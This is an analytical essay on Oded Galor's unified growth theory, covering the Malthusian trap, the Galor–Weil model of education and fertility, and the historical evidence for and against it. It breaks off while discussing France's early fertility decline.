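# Oded Galor's unified growth theory and the escape from the Malthusian trap

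## The Malthusian trap and what the theory sets out to explain

Unified growth theory is an attempt to explain, within one model, why living standards stagnated for most of human history and why they then began to rise without falling back. Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, has developed it since the late 1990s, at first with David Weil. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2025) puts the rise in world income per person over the past two centuries at fourteen-fold. By the usual estimates, income per person had hardly changed for millennia before that.

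Galor estimates that the world's population grew 400-fold between the beginnings of farming, some 12,000 years ago, and the industrial era. The tools and crops of 10,000 BCE could hardly have fed that many people. People became far better at producing food, so a lack of invention cannot explain why the average person seems to have ended up no richer.

### Malthus's mechanism

The usual explanation goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who published it in 1798, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that land is in fixed supply, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. The second is that population grows faster when people live better, because they have more children and fewer people die of hunger and disease.

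*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) uses the potato in Ireland as an example of the Malthusian trap. The new crop fed more people from the same land, which should at first have left families better off. But better-off families raised more surviving children, those children needed land, and the plots shrank. Over the century before the Great Famine, Ireland's population grew greatly, but its standard of living did not improve.

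*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) models income per worker as y = (AX/L)^α, where A is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters in production. Each child has a single parent in the model. Each adult spends a fraction γ of income on children, who cost ρ each, and so raises γy/ρ of them. Population stops changing when that number equals one, which happens at y = ρ/γ. This level of income does not depend on technology or land, but the size of the population at that point is proportional to both.

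Suppose α is one half and the potato doubles A. Income jumps by 41%. Adults who used to raise one child each now raise 1.41, and the next generation, sharing the same fields, earns only 19% more than people did before the potato. The two generations after that earn 9% and 4% more than the original income, while the population climbs towards twice its old size. In this Malthusian trap, better technology or more land eventually raises population and leaves long-run income per person unchanged. The mechanism also works in reverse. After the Black Death the survivors had more land each and earned more, and on Malthus's account their numbers should then have grown until the gain was gone.

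### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide economic history into three phases according to how income per person changes and how population growth responds to it.

In the Malthusian regime, income per person is flat and technology advances very slowly. Galor and Weil collect estimates from several historians that European output per person did not grow between 500 and 1500, that the English real wage was about the same in 1800 as in 1300, and that Chinese wages were lower at the end of the eighteenth century than at the start of the first. World population grew by 0.064% a year between the year 1 and 1750, slow enough that doubling would take more than a thousand years.

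In the Post-Malthusian regime, income per person and population growth rise together. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820. In both periods population growth absorbed two-thirds of the increase, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. The split was similar in the United Kingdom, the region's fastest-growing economy, where output grew by 1.1% a year and population by 0.7% between 1700 and 1820. Malthus's link between income and population still held, and income per person kept rising only because output growth kept accelerating.

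In the Modern Growth regime, the link between income and population growth reverses. Income grows fast while population growth is moderate or falling, and the poorest countries have the fastest-growing populations. Western Europe's population growth was 40% as large as its output growth between 1820 and 1870, and 20% as large between 1929 and 1990. The demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, separates this regime from the Post-Malthusian regime before it. An acceleration of technological progress separates the Post-Malthusian regime from the earlier Malthusian regime.

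### Why Galor wanted a single model

Economists already had models of modern growth, and some had models of Malthusian stagnation. The standard growth models, from Robert Solow's in 1956 to those of the early 1990s, described economies that were already growing. Galor complains that they "parachuted" societies into the modern regime. Most work on population also focused on the modern period, since it tried to explain why rich families have few children today. Separate models of stagnation and growth don't explain how economies moved from one to the other, or why some countries did so a century before others.

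Galor rejects, on historical grounds, the idea that a single outside shock such as the Industrial Revolution moved economies from stagnation to growth. In that account, an economy has two stable steady states, one poor and one rich, to which it returns after small disturbances. A large enough shock would move it from the poor state to the rich one. But Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that British productivity rose gradually in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The early advances also brought a surge in population and only modest gains in income.

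A gradual escape is hard to model because a stable steady state pulls the economy back. In Galor's theory, some quantity grows slowly for thousands of years with almost no effect on income, until it passes a threshold and the poor steady state disappears. In the 2000 model, that quantity is the size of the population. Galor compares the process to a kettle, where the water looks calm for a long time while it heats and then boils. He reserves the name "unified growth theory" for models that generate the whole sequence internally, which excludes, for example, models that take technological progress as given.

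Galor and Weil presented the core model in a paper that circulated from 1997 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Galor named the theory in a 2005 handbook chapter and explained it in full in his book *Unified Growth Theory* (2011). *The Journey of Humanity* (2022) retells it for general readers.

### Did population really absorb the gains?

The theory assumes that technology advanced before 1800 and that population growth absorbed the gains. Dinopoulos, in a review of Galor's 2011 book *Unified Growth Theory*, found the idea plausible but called most of its historical evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Ashraf and Galor's study is the most ambitious attempt to provide firmer evidence. If Malthus was right, places with better technology or better land in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 should have had denser populations but should not have been richer.

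Dense populations may themselves produce better technology, so Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that later population could not have influenced. They used the number of years since a region had adopted farming. Regions that adopted farming early still had more advanced writing, metalwork and transport thousands of years later. As a further safeguard, they predicted the date of farming from the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that had lived in each region in prehistory.

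Population density data for 1500 covered 147 countries, but income data covered only 31, so both comparisons used those 31. A 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density and 0.16% higher income per person. A 1% improvement in land productivity was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for the years 1 and 1000 had the same pattern.

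This result fits Malthus's theory, but the evidence on income is weaker than it looks. With only 31 countries, the margin of error is wide, and an income effect of 0.4% would also be compatible with the estimate. The sample was too small for Ashraf and Galor to apply their prehistoric safeguard to income. They also worried that Angus Maddison, whose income estimates they used, might have filled gaps by assuming that early societies were all about equally poor, which would build the conclusion into the data. When they reweighted the countries to address this, the estimated effect of early farming on income stayed well below its effect on density, but in one version it rose to 0.29% for the year 1, against 1.01% for density. These estimates support the claim that early farming raised population density much more than income, but they don't establish that it had no effect on income.

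The density figures have a different problem. They come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021; journal version 2023) that for most countries before 1500 they are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones themselves wrote that there was almost no basis for estimating Germany's population before the late Middle Ages, but they still gave estimates. In their atlas, the estimated population of 35% of countries exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000.

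Guinnane's most damaging criticism is that the population data may be circular. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they believed it had. If they gave larger populations to regions with older and more productive farming because they assumed that such farming fed more people, then a correlation between early farming and density partly reflects their own assumption. Ashraf and Galor introduced a further problem by splitting the atlas's regions into modern countries with the same density within each region, which produced about three-quarters of their African observations. When Guinnane dropped the countries created this way, the main result remained statistically significant but its size changed dramatically. The direction of the effect therefore survives this check, but the elasticities deserve little trust. Reweighting cannot remove the circularity,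 because better population figures do not exist for most of the world.

*Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) uses the same totals for a broader attack. It fits a smooth hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises in proportion to its height, to Maddison's population series and concludes that there was no stagnation, takeoff or trap. Nielsen's *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Economic Growth in Africa* (2015) makes the same case from African output, though it finds a shift to faster growth around 1820.

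Smoothly accelerating totals for output and population would be consistent with the theory. Income per person is the ratio of output to population, and the ratio of two smooth curves can stay nearly flat for centuries and then climb steeply. The regimes differ in how population growth responds to income, which can't be seen from totals alone. Galor and Weil also assume that more people meant faster invention, which would make the population's growth rate rise with its size. Michael Kremer had reported this pattern in 1993 as evidence for the idea. Some of the smoothness also comes from McEvedy and Jones, who preferred figures that lay on a steadily rising curve.

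### The English evidence

England has far better sources, which allow a closer look at the mechanism. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared real wages with population from 1250 to 1870. If land is fixed and techniques do not change, the wage depends only on the number of workers, and the two should move along a single downward-sloping curve. They did so until the early seventeenth century. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

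English productivity began to grow slowly well before the steam engine, which fits Galor's view that growth built up gradually. The long stagnation before that supports his theory less than it seems to. If productivity did not grow at all between 1250 and 1600, there was no progress for population growth to absorb, so the flat wage over those centuries is weak evidence on whether population growth would have absorbed any.

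Malthus's second assumption, that higher incomes make population grow faster, also holds only weakly in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and the lower estimate, which assumes that days worked per year were constant, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Half of the adjustment took a single generation in the potato example above, but 116 years in their estimates for England before industrialisation, or 354 if days worked were constant. Such slow adjustment allows long periods of prosperity. Sustained productivity growth of only 3% per decade would eventually have doubled the wage, which may explain how places such as Song China and the Dutch Republic stayed comparatively rich for so long.

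Their result on land is the hardest to reconcile with Galor's theory. Steam power ran on coal, whereas earlier sources of energy had needed fields and forests, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production (the α of the potato example) fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. Galor and Weil's model holds it constant. With land less important, population growth depressed wages less than it once had. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues projects that productivity growth of 6% per decade would have raised wages 19-fold even without a demographic transition, though this would have taken centuries. Galor holds that the fall in fertility freed economic growth from the offsetting effect of population growth, but on these estimates that effect had begun to weaken in England while families were still large.

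## How the Galor–Weil model produces the escape

In Galor and Weil's model, technology begins to change fast enough to make education worthwhile, which ends stagnation and later lowers fertility. The link between technological change and education comes from the economist Theodore Schultz, who wrote about farming in 1964. School adds little where methods have stayed the same for generations, because children learn what they need by watching their parents. Education becomes more useful when methods keep changing, since the parents' experience is less relevant and people need to judge new methods.

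### Production and the family's time

Total output is Y = H^α(AX)^(1−α). As in the potato example, A stands for technology and X for land. H is total labour, which equals the number of workers, L, multiplied by the human capital of each, h. The exponent α now measures the importance of labour, and 1−α that of land. Output per worker is therefore h^α x^(1−α), where x = AX/L is effective resources per worker. Since land is fixed, x rises only when technology grows faster than population. The model has no machines and no landowners, so workers receive everything they produce. Galor and Weil made these simplifications to keep the model solvable, and they argue that adding capital would not change its main results.

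People live for two periods, childhood and adulthood. Each child has one parent, and adults divide one unit of time between paid work and raising children. Raising a child takes τq + τe·e of that unit, where τq is the time needed regardless of education, e is the child's education, and τe is the time each unit of education adds. A parent's potential income, z = wh, is what full-time work would earn, where w is the wage per unit of human capital and h is the parent's human capital.

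Parents choose their own consumption c, the number of children n and the children's education to maximise c^(1−γ)(w′nh′)^γ. The primes mark the next generation, so w′nh′ is the children's combined potential income as adults. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much parents value that income relative to their own consumption. Parents' consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level, c̃.

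Parents with enough income spend a fraction γ of their time on children, however high the wage. A higher wage makes them richer, but it also raises the earnings they lose for each hour away from work, and the two effects cancel. Poorer parents must work for a fraction c̃/z of their time to survive, where c̃ is subsistence consumption and z is the income they could earn by working full-time. They spend the remaining 1 − c̃/z on their children, so a higher income frees time and raises the number of children they have. The subsistence constraint stops binding when z reaches c̃/(1−γ). Beyond that point income has no effect on family size, so Malthus's link between income and births holds in the model only for people near subsistence.

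### When education begins to pay

A child's human capital, h(e, g), depends on education, e, and on g, the proportional growth of technology between one generation and the next. Education raises human capital with diminishing returns, while faster technological change lowers it by making old skills obsolete. Education also reduces this loss. Galor and Weil assume that new technology still raises output on balance.

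Suppose parents set aside an amount of time T for their children. If each child receives education e, they can raise T/(τq + τe·e) children, so they choose the e that maximizes h(e, g)/(τq + τe·e), the human capital obtained per unit of time. This choice does not depend on T, so richer parents in the model do not choose more education.

A first small amount of education is worthwhile only if it raises a child's human capital by a larger percentage than it raises the time parents need to bring up the child. Galor and Weil assume that the gain is too small when technology stands still. As g rises, the skills of an uneducated child erode more, so the percentage gain from education grows until, at a threshold ĝ, it equals the percentage increase in time. Parents educate their children only when g exceeds ĝ, and they provide more education the faster technology changes. Because an educated child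 takes more time to raise, they also have fewer children than they otherwise would.

In the Galor–Weil model, the speed of technological change causes the demographic transition, whereas most earlier explanations had attributed it to the high level of income in modern economies. Under the model, parents in a rich economy with static technology would have no reason to educate their children.

### A numerical illustration

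Galor and Weil described these functions only by their general shape. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, gave them exact forms, setting τq = τ, τe = 1 and h = (e + ρτ)/(e + ρτ + g), where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of basic childcare time that also builds skills. Maximising h/(τ + e) then gives e = √(gτ(1−ρ)) − ρτ when g exceeds the threshold ĝ = ρ²τ/(1−ρ), and e = 0 otherwise.

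The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real economy. They use τ = 0.15, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.225. Parents then begin to educate their children when technology grows by more than 7.5% per generation, and the subsistence constraint stops binding when potential income reaches 1.29 times subsistence.

| Growth of technology per generation | Potential income (subsistence = 1) | Education, e | Time cost of each child | Population growth | Growth of effective resources per worker |
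|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.19 | 0 | 0.15 | 5% | 0% |
| 12% | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | above 1.29 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0% | 30% |

With technology growing at 5%, population growth absorbs all of the progress, and the economy is in the Malthusian trap.

At 12%, parents can spare 18% of their time for children. Without education, each parent could raise 1.20 children, and population would outgrow technology. But raising a child with a little education takes more time, so each parent raises 1.06 instead. In this Post-Malthusian regime, population grows slightly faster than before, but technology grows faster still.

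When technology improves by 30% per generation, the subsistence constraint no longer binds. Parents spend 22.5% of their time on children, which is just enough to raise one child per parent, so population is constant. Effective resources per worker therefore also grow by 30% per generation. If α is 0.6, the value Lagerlöf uses, this growth raises output per worker by about 11%, provided human capital stays the same.

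In this example, human capital falls even as education rises, because faster technological change makes more skills obsolete. It falls from 0.60 in the first case to 0.44 in the second and 0.33 in the third. Education limits the loss, since human capital would have fallen to 0.20 in the third case without it. The gains in income come from technology.

In the 12% case, potential income has risen, but parents use the whole gain to spend more time with their children, so their actual earnings stay at subsistence. Galor and Weil concede in a footnote that income per person, taken literally, does not rise in their Post-Malthusian regime. They attribute this to the assumption that raising children takes only parents' time. If parents paid for schooling, teachers' earnings would count as output and measured income would rise. This fix is plausible, but the 2000 model itself does not produce the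 rise in income that defines the phase.

### How the stagnant state disappears

Technological progress is an outcome of the model. Galor and Weil write it as g(e, L), which rises with the education (e) and number (L) of current adults. They argue that a larger population has more ideas, creates more demand for them and spreads them faster; this influence of population size is the scale effect. Some progress occurs even when nobody has any education.

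An economy without education therefore has technological growth of g(0, L), and it stays uneducated as long as this is below ĝ. With a small population, the only steady state is one without education, and any education that one generation acquired would fade in later ones. But technology still advances a little, so the population grows, and a larger population makes technology advance slightly faster.

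With a medium-sized population, a second stable steady state appears, in which high education and fast technological progress sustain each other. An economy that starts without education stays that way because g(0, L) is still below the threshold. Galor and Weil do not rely on a shock to move it to the high-education state.

Once the population is large enough to push g(0, L) above ĝ, the stagnant steady state disappears and only the one with high education remains, so the economy moves towards it. Parents start to educate their children, who then speed up technological progress, and faster progress makes still more education worthwhile. Population growth rises while parents are still close to subsistence, then falls once the subsistence constraint stops binding.

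Lagerlöf's version of the growth function, g = (e + ρτ)a(L), illustrates the strength of the feedback. The term a(L) rises with population, and in the example above the threshold lies at a(L) = 1. Suppose a(L) has reached 2 and stays there. Without education, technology would grow by 15% per generation. Parents respond to this growth by educating their children, which raises the rate to 21%, then 25%, then 28%, until it approaches 30%. Half of the final growth rate comes from education. With these functions, there is no medium-sized case with two stable states, so education rises gradually from zero. Lagerlöf notes that slightly different functions would restore the medium case and probably make the transition much faster.

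### Simulating the whole path

In a 2006 article, Lagerlöf simulated the full model with generations of 20 years. He chose the parameters to give the modern economy income growth of 2.4% a year with a constant population, so the model's fit to modern growth doesn't test the theory. The path leading there is more informative. After about 600 years of stagnation, technological and population growth rise together, and then population growth falls while technology continues to accelerate. Income grows slowly for a long time after technology starts to accelerate, because population growth dilutes the gains. The length of the stagnation depends on how small a starting population he chose, so it is not a prediction.

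Lagerlöf plots averages over five generations to make the long-run pattern visible. The unsmoothed results look much less like history. When the population is large, income is close to subsistence and parents can spare almost no time for children, so the next generation is tiny. Its members have plenty of land and raise large families, and the cycle begins again. If the basic time needed to raise a child is below about 13.5% of a parent's time, the population eventually dies out. Raising it to 28% nearly removes the cycles, but he regards 15% as an upper bound if this figure is taken literally. Letting adults live longer does not remove the cycles.

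Lagerlöf defends the cycles as roughly matching the large swings in Europe's historical population, including the Black Death, and points out that epidemics are deadlier in overcrowded places. The resemblance is loose, since plague killed people already born, while the model's population collapses because parents cannot afford children.

He also caps the scale effect, so that beyond a certain size a larger population no longer speeds up technological progress. Modern data support this assumption. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had increased greatly while American growth had stayed fairly constant since the Second World War.

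### Does a larger population invent faster?

The scale effect is the most vulnerable part of the model, because it seems to predict that the largest societies should have escaped first. Broadberry (2011), in *Recent developments in the theory of very long run growth*, observes that China's population grew from 100 million in 1685 to 300 million in 1790 without any comparable acceleration in technology. Mughal India, another large economy, also stagnated. England escaped before either, with a far smaller population.

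One answer is that the relevant population is the world's, since ideas cross borders. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, endorses the historian Peer Vries's objection that the theory then cannot explain why growth began in Britain, and that if the relevant population is a country's own, larger and more urban civilisations should have come first. The second point seems to me decisive against a purely national scale effect. The first is weaker, because a theory can explain roughly when humanity escaped without explaining where the escape began.

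English history also gives little support to a national scale effect. The population was about the same size in 1630 as in 1300, yet productivity was growing in the seventeenth century but not in the fourteenth. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, tested the relationship statistically and found no evidence that a larger English population led to faster technological progress. This is strong evidence against a large effect within England over a few centuries. It is weaker evidence against a small effect across Eurasia over millennia, which a single country's records could hardly reveal.

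Crafts and Mills also reported results that bear on the subsistence constraint. They found that low wages in England did not raise mortality, and that by the mid-seventeenth century they no longer tended to reduce births. In the model, by contrast, income influences births until the Modern Growth regime. In a later article, *Considering the Counterfactual* (2022), they estimated how fast the English population could grow without lowering real wages. The rate rose from 0.4% a year before 1760 to 1.5% afterwards, which fits the idea that technology was beginning to outpace population growth. But they also found that outside shocks sharply increased population growth in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, so rising incomes, the model's explanation for the surge, account for at most part of it.

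Galor explains the timing by arguing that population and technology reinforced each other everywhere, but at different speeds. He argues that societies moved faster if they protected property rights, spread knowledge, looked to the future and traded more, and that geography also mattered. In the model, such advantages would give a small country a higher g for the same L, so it could cross the threshold before a larger one. Galor and Weil add that imported grain and emigration to the New World eased Europe's shortage of land when incomes were rising but fertility had not yet fallen. These answers can reconcile the model with England's lead, but they also mean that the order in which countries escaped no longer tests the scale effect, because some other advantage can account for any exception.

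Galor cites Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010) as statistical support for the link between population and technology. *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* uses patent applications to measure invention in Britain from 1620 to 2006. Over the long run, a 1% larger labour force was associated with roughly 2% to 3% more patents, as one would expect if more people invent more. The study also supports the Malthusian part of the theory. Population growth held back productivity in the earlier centuries, and productivity hardly rose before about 1825, although patenting had surged since about 1750.

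However, the number of patents per worker predicted productivity growth. Madsen and colleagues conclude that Britain's experience fits a theory in which a larger economy spreads its research across more kinds of products, so a larger population does not by itself produce faster growth. Their results support Galor on the importance of invention and the drag from population growth, but they are poor evidence for the scale effect.

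### Whether the escape needs an outside push

The claim that no outside shock was needed depends heavily on this disputed assumption. Jones built a similar model in 2001 with a weaker scale effect. As Broadberry explains, that model produces an industrial revolution only if institutions change to give inventors a larger share of the economy's consumption, and it does not explain that change. Foreman-Peck and Zhou (2020) fitted a model in the same tradition to England and concluded that the demographic catastrophes after the Black Death triggered the escape.

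Galor and Weil describe how the escape could happen without population growth. If the return to education depended on the level of technology rather than its rate of change, even a constant population would eventually find schooling worthwhile. They rejected this because it would mean that new technology had favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones. Galor later proposed another trigger that does not depend on population size, the gradual spread of traits that favour investment in children.

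Because of the scale effect, growth in the Modern Growth regime also depends on what happens to population. If population keeps growing, education and technological growth keep rising, and if it shrinks, both fall. The rate of growth is steady only if population is constant. Galor and Weil say the model makes no firm prediction about which of these will happen, beyond an initial fall in population growth once the subsistence constraint stops binding. They note that Jones's approach, in which technological progress depends on how fast the population grows rather than on its size, would give a stable result. Slower population growth would then slow technological progress, which would lead parents to have more children again.

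Galor and Weil acknowledge that the model does not fully apply to countries that are developing today. These countries can import technology, so their own population size no longer determines how fast they progress. They can also import medicine, and as a result some countries that are poor even by the standards of nineteenth-century Europe have had far faster population growth than Europe ever did.

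## Education, family size and the fall in fertility

In Galor and Weil's model, fast technological change raises the return to education, so parents have fewer children and educate them better, and population growth falls. The model would not fit the historical record if new machines had replaced skilled workers, if children in large families had received as much schooling as other children, or if birth rates had fallen for unrelated reasons.

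### Steam engines and skills

If Schultz is right, any change in methods should make education more useful. Galor and Weil accept that a technology may reduce the need for skill in the long run, which would weaken the effect. They argue only that its introduction usually favours the educated. Early factories may have been exceptions, since English workers smashed machines they expected to make their skills worthless.

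Franck and Galor (2022), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity in Early Phases of Industrialisation*, compared French regions that had adopted steam engines to different degrees. Educated regions may have been quicker to buy engines, so Franck and Galor estimated the engines' effect using each region's distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where a steam engine first ran commercially in France, in 1732. Engines spread outwards from there, so nearby regions had more of them for reasons that probably had little to do with their schools. Steam engines raised basic literacy and numeracy in these regions, but not the share of pupils in middle and high schools.

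De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf (2020), in *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, applied the same approach to English counties. They counted the 2,207 steam engines installed by 1800 and classified 2.6 million male workers by the skill their occupations required. They used the presence of Carboniferous rock, which holds the coal that engines burned, instead of distance.

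If a county with no steam engines had acquired as many per person as the West Riding of Yorkshire, an early industrial centre, its share of unskilled workers would have fallen by an estimated 13 percentage points, from an average of 42%. But the estimates also imply that it would have had 64% fewer primary schools per person and that the gap between male and female literacy would have widened by 11 points. Steam had no clear effect on men's literacy.

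Galor cites this study as evidence that technology and skill went together in England, but this was true only of working skills, not of schooling. Even the rise in working skills is hard to equate with education in the model, because De Pleijt and colleagues think it mostly reflects a move from farms to factories. A farm labourer's son who learned to run a machine would count as more skilled even if his parents had spent nothing extra on him, whereas in the model fertility falls only because education makes each child more costly to raise. The engineers and machine makers, whose numbers also rose with the use of steam engines, fit the model better, since their training took years and often required a fee.

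### Did schools matter to the first Industrial Revolution?

Many economic historians doubt that new technology increased the demand for schooling early in the Industrial Revolution. Joel Mokyr attributes much of Britain's technological lead to a small group of engineers, instrument makers and millwrights who could build and repair what inventors designed. They learned their trades mainly through apprenticeship. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared growth across English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy explained little. According to de Pleijt, the share of boys entering secondary school even fell, from one in seven at the end of the seventeenth century to one in thirty by the 1880s.

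Two recent studies complicate this view. In *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England*, de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis (2026) linked the founding of endowed primary schools to 350,000 apprenticeships between 1711 and 1805. The number of these schools had risen from 314 in 1675 to 1,352 in 1750, before the factories. About 60% of the foundations and educational funds came from wills, so their timing depended on when a donor died rather than on what local employers needed. A new school raised the number of apprentices by about 10% in trades that required reading, writing and mathematics, but had no effect on other trades. Parishes with these schools also produced more patents several decades later.

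This is good evidence that education helped technology, a link the model depends on. It is much weaker evidence on whether technology made parents want education, because donors paid for the schools, often to keep the poor loyal to the Church of England.

Henderson (2024), in *The expansion of basic education during 'deskilling' technological change*, questions the literacy figures. Historians usually measure literacy by whether people signed their names when they married. But Sunday schools, which were popular in industrial districts, taught only reading, because they considered writing improper on the Sabbath. Henderson instead measured how often people rounded their ages, and concluded that industry did increase basic education. He thinks the schooling showed employers that a child was willing to give up free time, rather than making the child more productive. Parents have reason to pay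 for schooling that raises a child's wage in either way, but schooling that only impresses employers would not speed up invention the way education does in the model. Sunday school also left children free to work during the week, so it can hardly have made them much more expensive to raise.

Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, answers the historians by placing the rise in demand for human capital in the second phase of industrialisation, close to the fall in fertility. This fits England better than the view that the first factories needed educated workers, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Technology in England had been advancing unusually fast for generations before mass schooling, and the 2000 model does not specify how fast it must advance before parents respond. Almost any date for the rise of schooling would therefore be compatible with some value of that threshold.

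### More children or more schooling

Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2010), in *The trade-off between fertility and education*, studied 334 Prussian counties in 1849, before the country's demographic transition. Counties with more children per woman had lower school enrolment. To find out which caused which, they used factors that directly affected only one of the two. For schooling, they used the concentration of landownership and the distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation, since Protestants wanted people to read the Bible. For family size, they used the ratio of men to women. They concluded that education and fertility each reduced the other. Counties with more schooling in 1849 also had larger falls in fertility between 1880 and 1905.

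The weak point is the use of distance from Wittenberg to estimate the effect of schooling. Protestant and Catholic families may have differed in their attitudes to marriage and birth control as well as to reading. If so, some of the apparent effect of schooling is an effect of religion. County averages also cannot show whether the parents who had fewer children were the ones who sent them to school.

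Klemp and Weisdorf (2019), in *Fecundity, Fertility and the Formation of Human Capital*, used English parish records to study individual families. Some couples conceive more easily than others, and those who had their first child soon after the wedding went on to have more children. Klemp and Weisdorf treated the time between the wedding and the first birth as a matter of biological luck. Children of couples who conceived slowly had fewer siblings and were more likely to become literate and enter skilled work. Citing an earlier draft that covered 26 parishes between 1580 and 1871, Galor reports that each additional sibling lowered literacy among all the children in a family.

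Clark and Cummins (2016), in *The Child Quality–Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1750–1880*, reached the opposite conclusion for much of the same period. They argue that English couples did little to limit births within marriage before about 1880, so family size was largely a matter of chance and families of very different sizes can be compared directly. They found that having more siblings had little or no effect on a child's education or occupation. In their view, a fundamental component of the economic theory of growth is missing.

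Both English studies rely on unplanned variation in family size. Clark and Cummins use all the variation, which gives them more information but requires that couples did not plan how many children to have. If richer or more capable parents had larger families, those advantages could hide any harm to children from having more siblings. Klemp and Weisdorf avoid this problem by using only the variation linked to the time between marriage and the first birth. Their method fails if whatever delayed the first birth, such as poor health or a husband working away from home, also affected the children in some other way. The studies also measure different outcomes. Signing one's name is a basic skill that an extra sibling could keep a poor child from learning, while families that could afford long schooling may have been able to afford it for every child.

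The theory could still be consistent with Clark and Cummins's result. In the model, parents provide no education while technology changes slowly, so an additional child doesn't reduce the others' schooling. If the return to schooling was low in England before 1870, the trade-off would hardly have appeared there. But someone who defends the theory this way can't also count Klemp and Weisdorf's result for the same centuries as straightforward support.

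Neither English study tests whether parents choose to have fewer children when education becomes more valuable, which is the choice that matters most to Galor. A campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910 provides a closer test. Hookworm is a parasite that left infected children less able to learn, so eradicating it raised the return to schooling. Because hookworm killed few people and rarely infected adults, the campaign had little effect on child mortality or parents' earnings. Bleakley and Lange (2009), in *Chronic disease burden and the interaction of education, fertility, and growth*, found that fertility fell as a result of the campaign. This supports the trade-off in one poor rural region, though the return to schooling rose because of better health rather than new technology.

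### Why birth rates fell

In 1871–80, England had 153.6 births a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. By 1901–10 the rate had fallen 29%, to 109.0. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Galor and Weil present the two changes as parts of the same shift, in which parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

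The rise in schooling and the fall in birth rates coincide only loosely. Schooling had more than doubled for children born in the 1850s, when birth rates had not yet begun to fall. The model can accommodate the delay, because rising incomes initially allow parents both to have more children and to educate them better. Parliament's decision to make school attendance compulsory in 1880 is harder to reconcile with the model. Because of the law, some of the later schooling was not the parents' choice, and a child in class could not earn a wage, which made children more expensive regardless of the value of their education. Galor argues that technology was still the ultimate cause, because demand for skills prompted the education reforms. If so, technology acted partly through legislation, which the 2000 model leaves out.

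Gary Becker proposed in 1960 that fertility fell because people became richer. As wages rise, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, and Becker thought this eventually outweighed parents' greater ability to afford children. Galor objects that fertility began to fall in the same decade in western European countries with very different incomes. Their growth rates were similar, ranging in north-western Europe only from 1.0% a year in the United Kingdom to 1.6% in Germany during the transition. He also cites Murtin's 2009 study of many countries between 1870 and 2000, in which higher income went with higher fertility once Murtin had accounted for education and mortality.

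This evidence is a serious problem for the idea that income alone reduced fertility, but it supports Galor's alternative less strongly. Similar growth rates across countries don't show that technological change had recently accelerated in all of them, and a new preference for small families that spread across borders would also have lowered births in many places at about the same time.

An older explanation is that fertility fell because child mortality did, but there are problems with its timing and logic. English mortality began to decline in the 1730s, some 140 years before the sharp fall in fertility, and births rose until 1800. When fewer children die, parents who want four surviving children need fewer births, but they still end up with four. The number of survivors falls only under special conditions, for example if parents had been having extra children as insurance and did not use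 the time they saved to raise more. Yet the number of survivors did fall, which is what slows population growth. Doepke calculated in 2005 that the decline in English child mortality between 1861 and 1951 should by itself have raised the number of surviving children per family.

Women's wages are a stronger candidate, and Galor treats them as a complement to his own explanation. In a model he and Weil published in 1996, machines reduce the value of physical strength, so women's wages rise relative to men's. While few women work for pay, higher male wages let couples afford more children. Once many women do, a rise in their wages increases the pay they give up by caring for children at home by a larger percentage than it increases the couple's total income, and births fall. T. Paul Schultz found in 1985 that women's relative wages played an important part in Sweden's fertility decline.

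This cause is hard to separate from education. Women in England were 76% as likely as men to be literate in 1840, and had caught up by 1900. Schooling made daughters more expensive to raise, and it later made their time more valuable when they had children of their own.

### France and the role of culture

None of these economic explanations easily accounts for France, where fertility began to fall in the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly a century before the rest of western Europe. France was not the richest country in Europe, its industry lagged behind Britain's, and mass schooling was still far off. Unlike in most other advanced economies, mortality did not fall before fertility.

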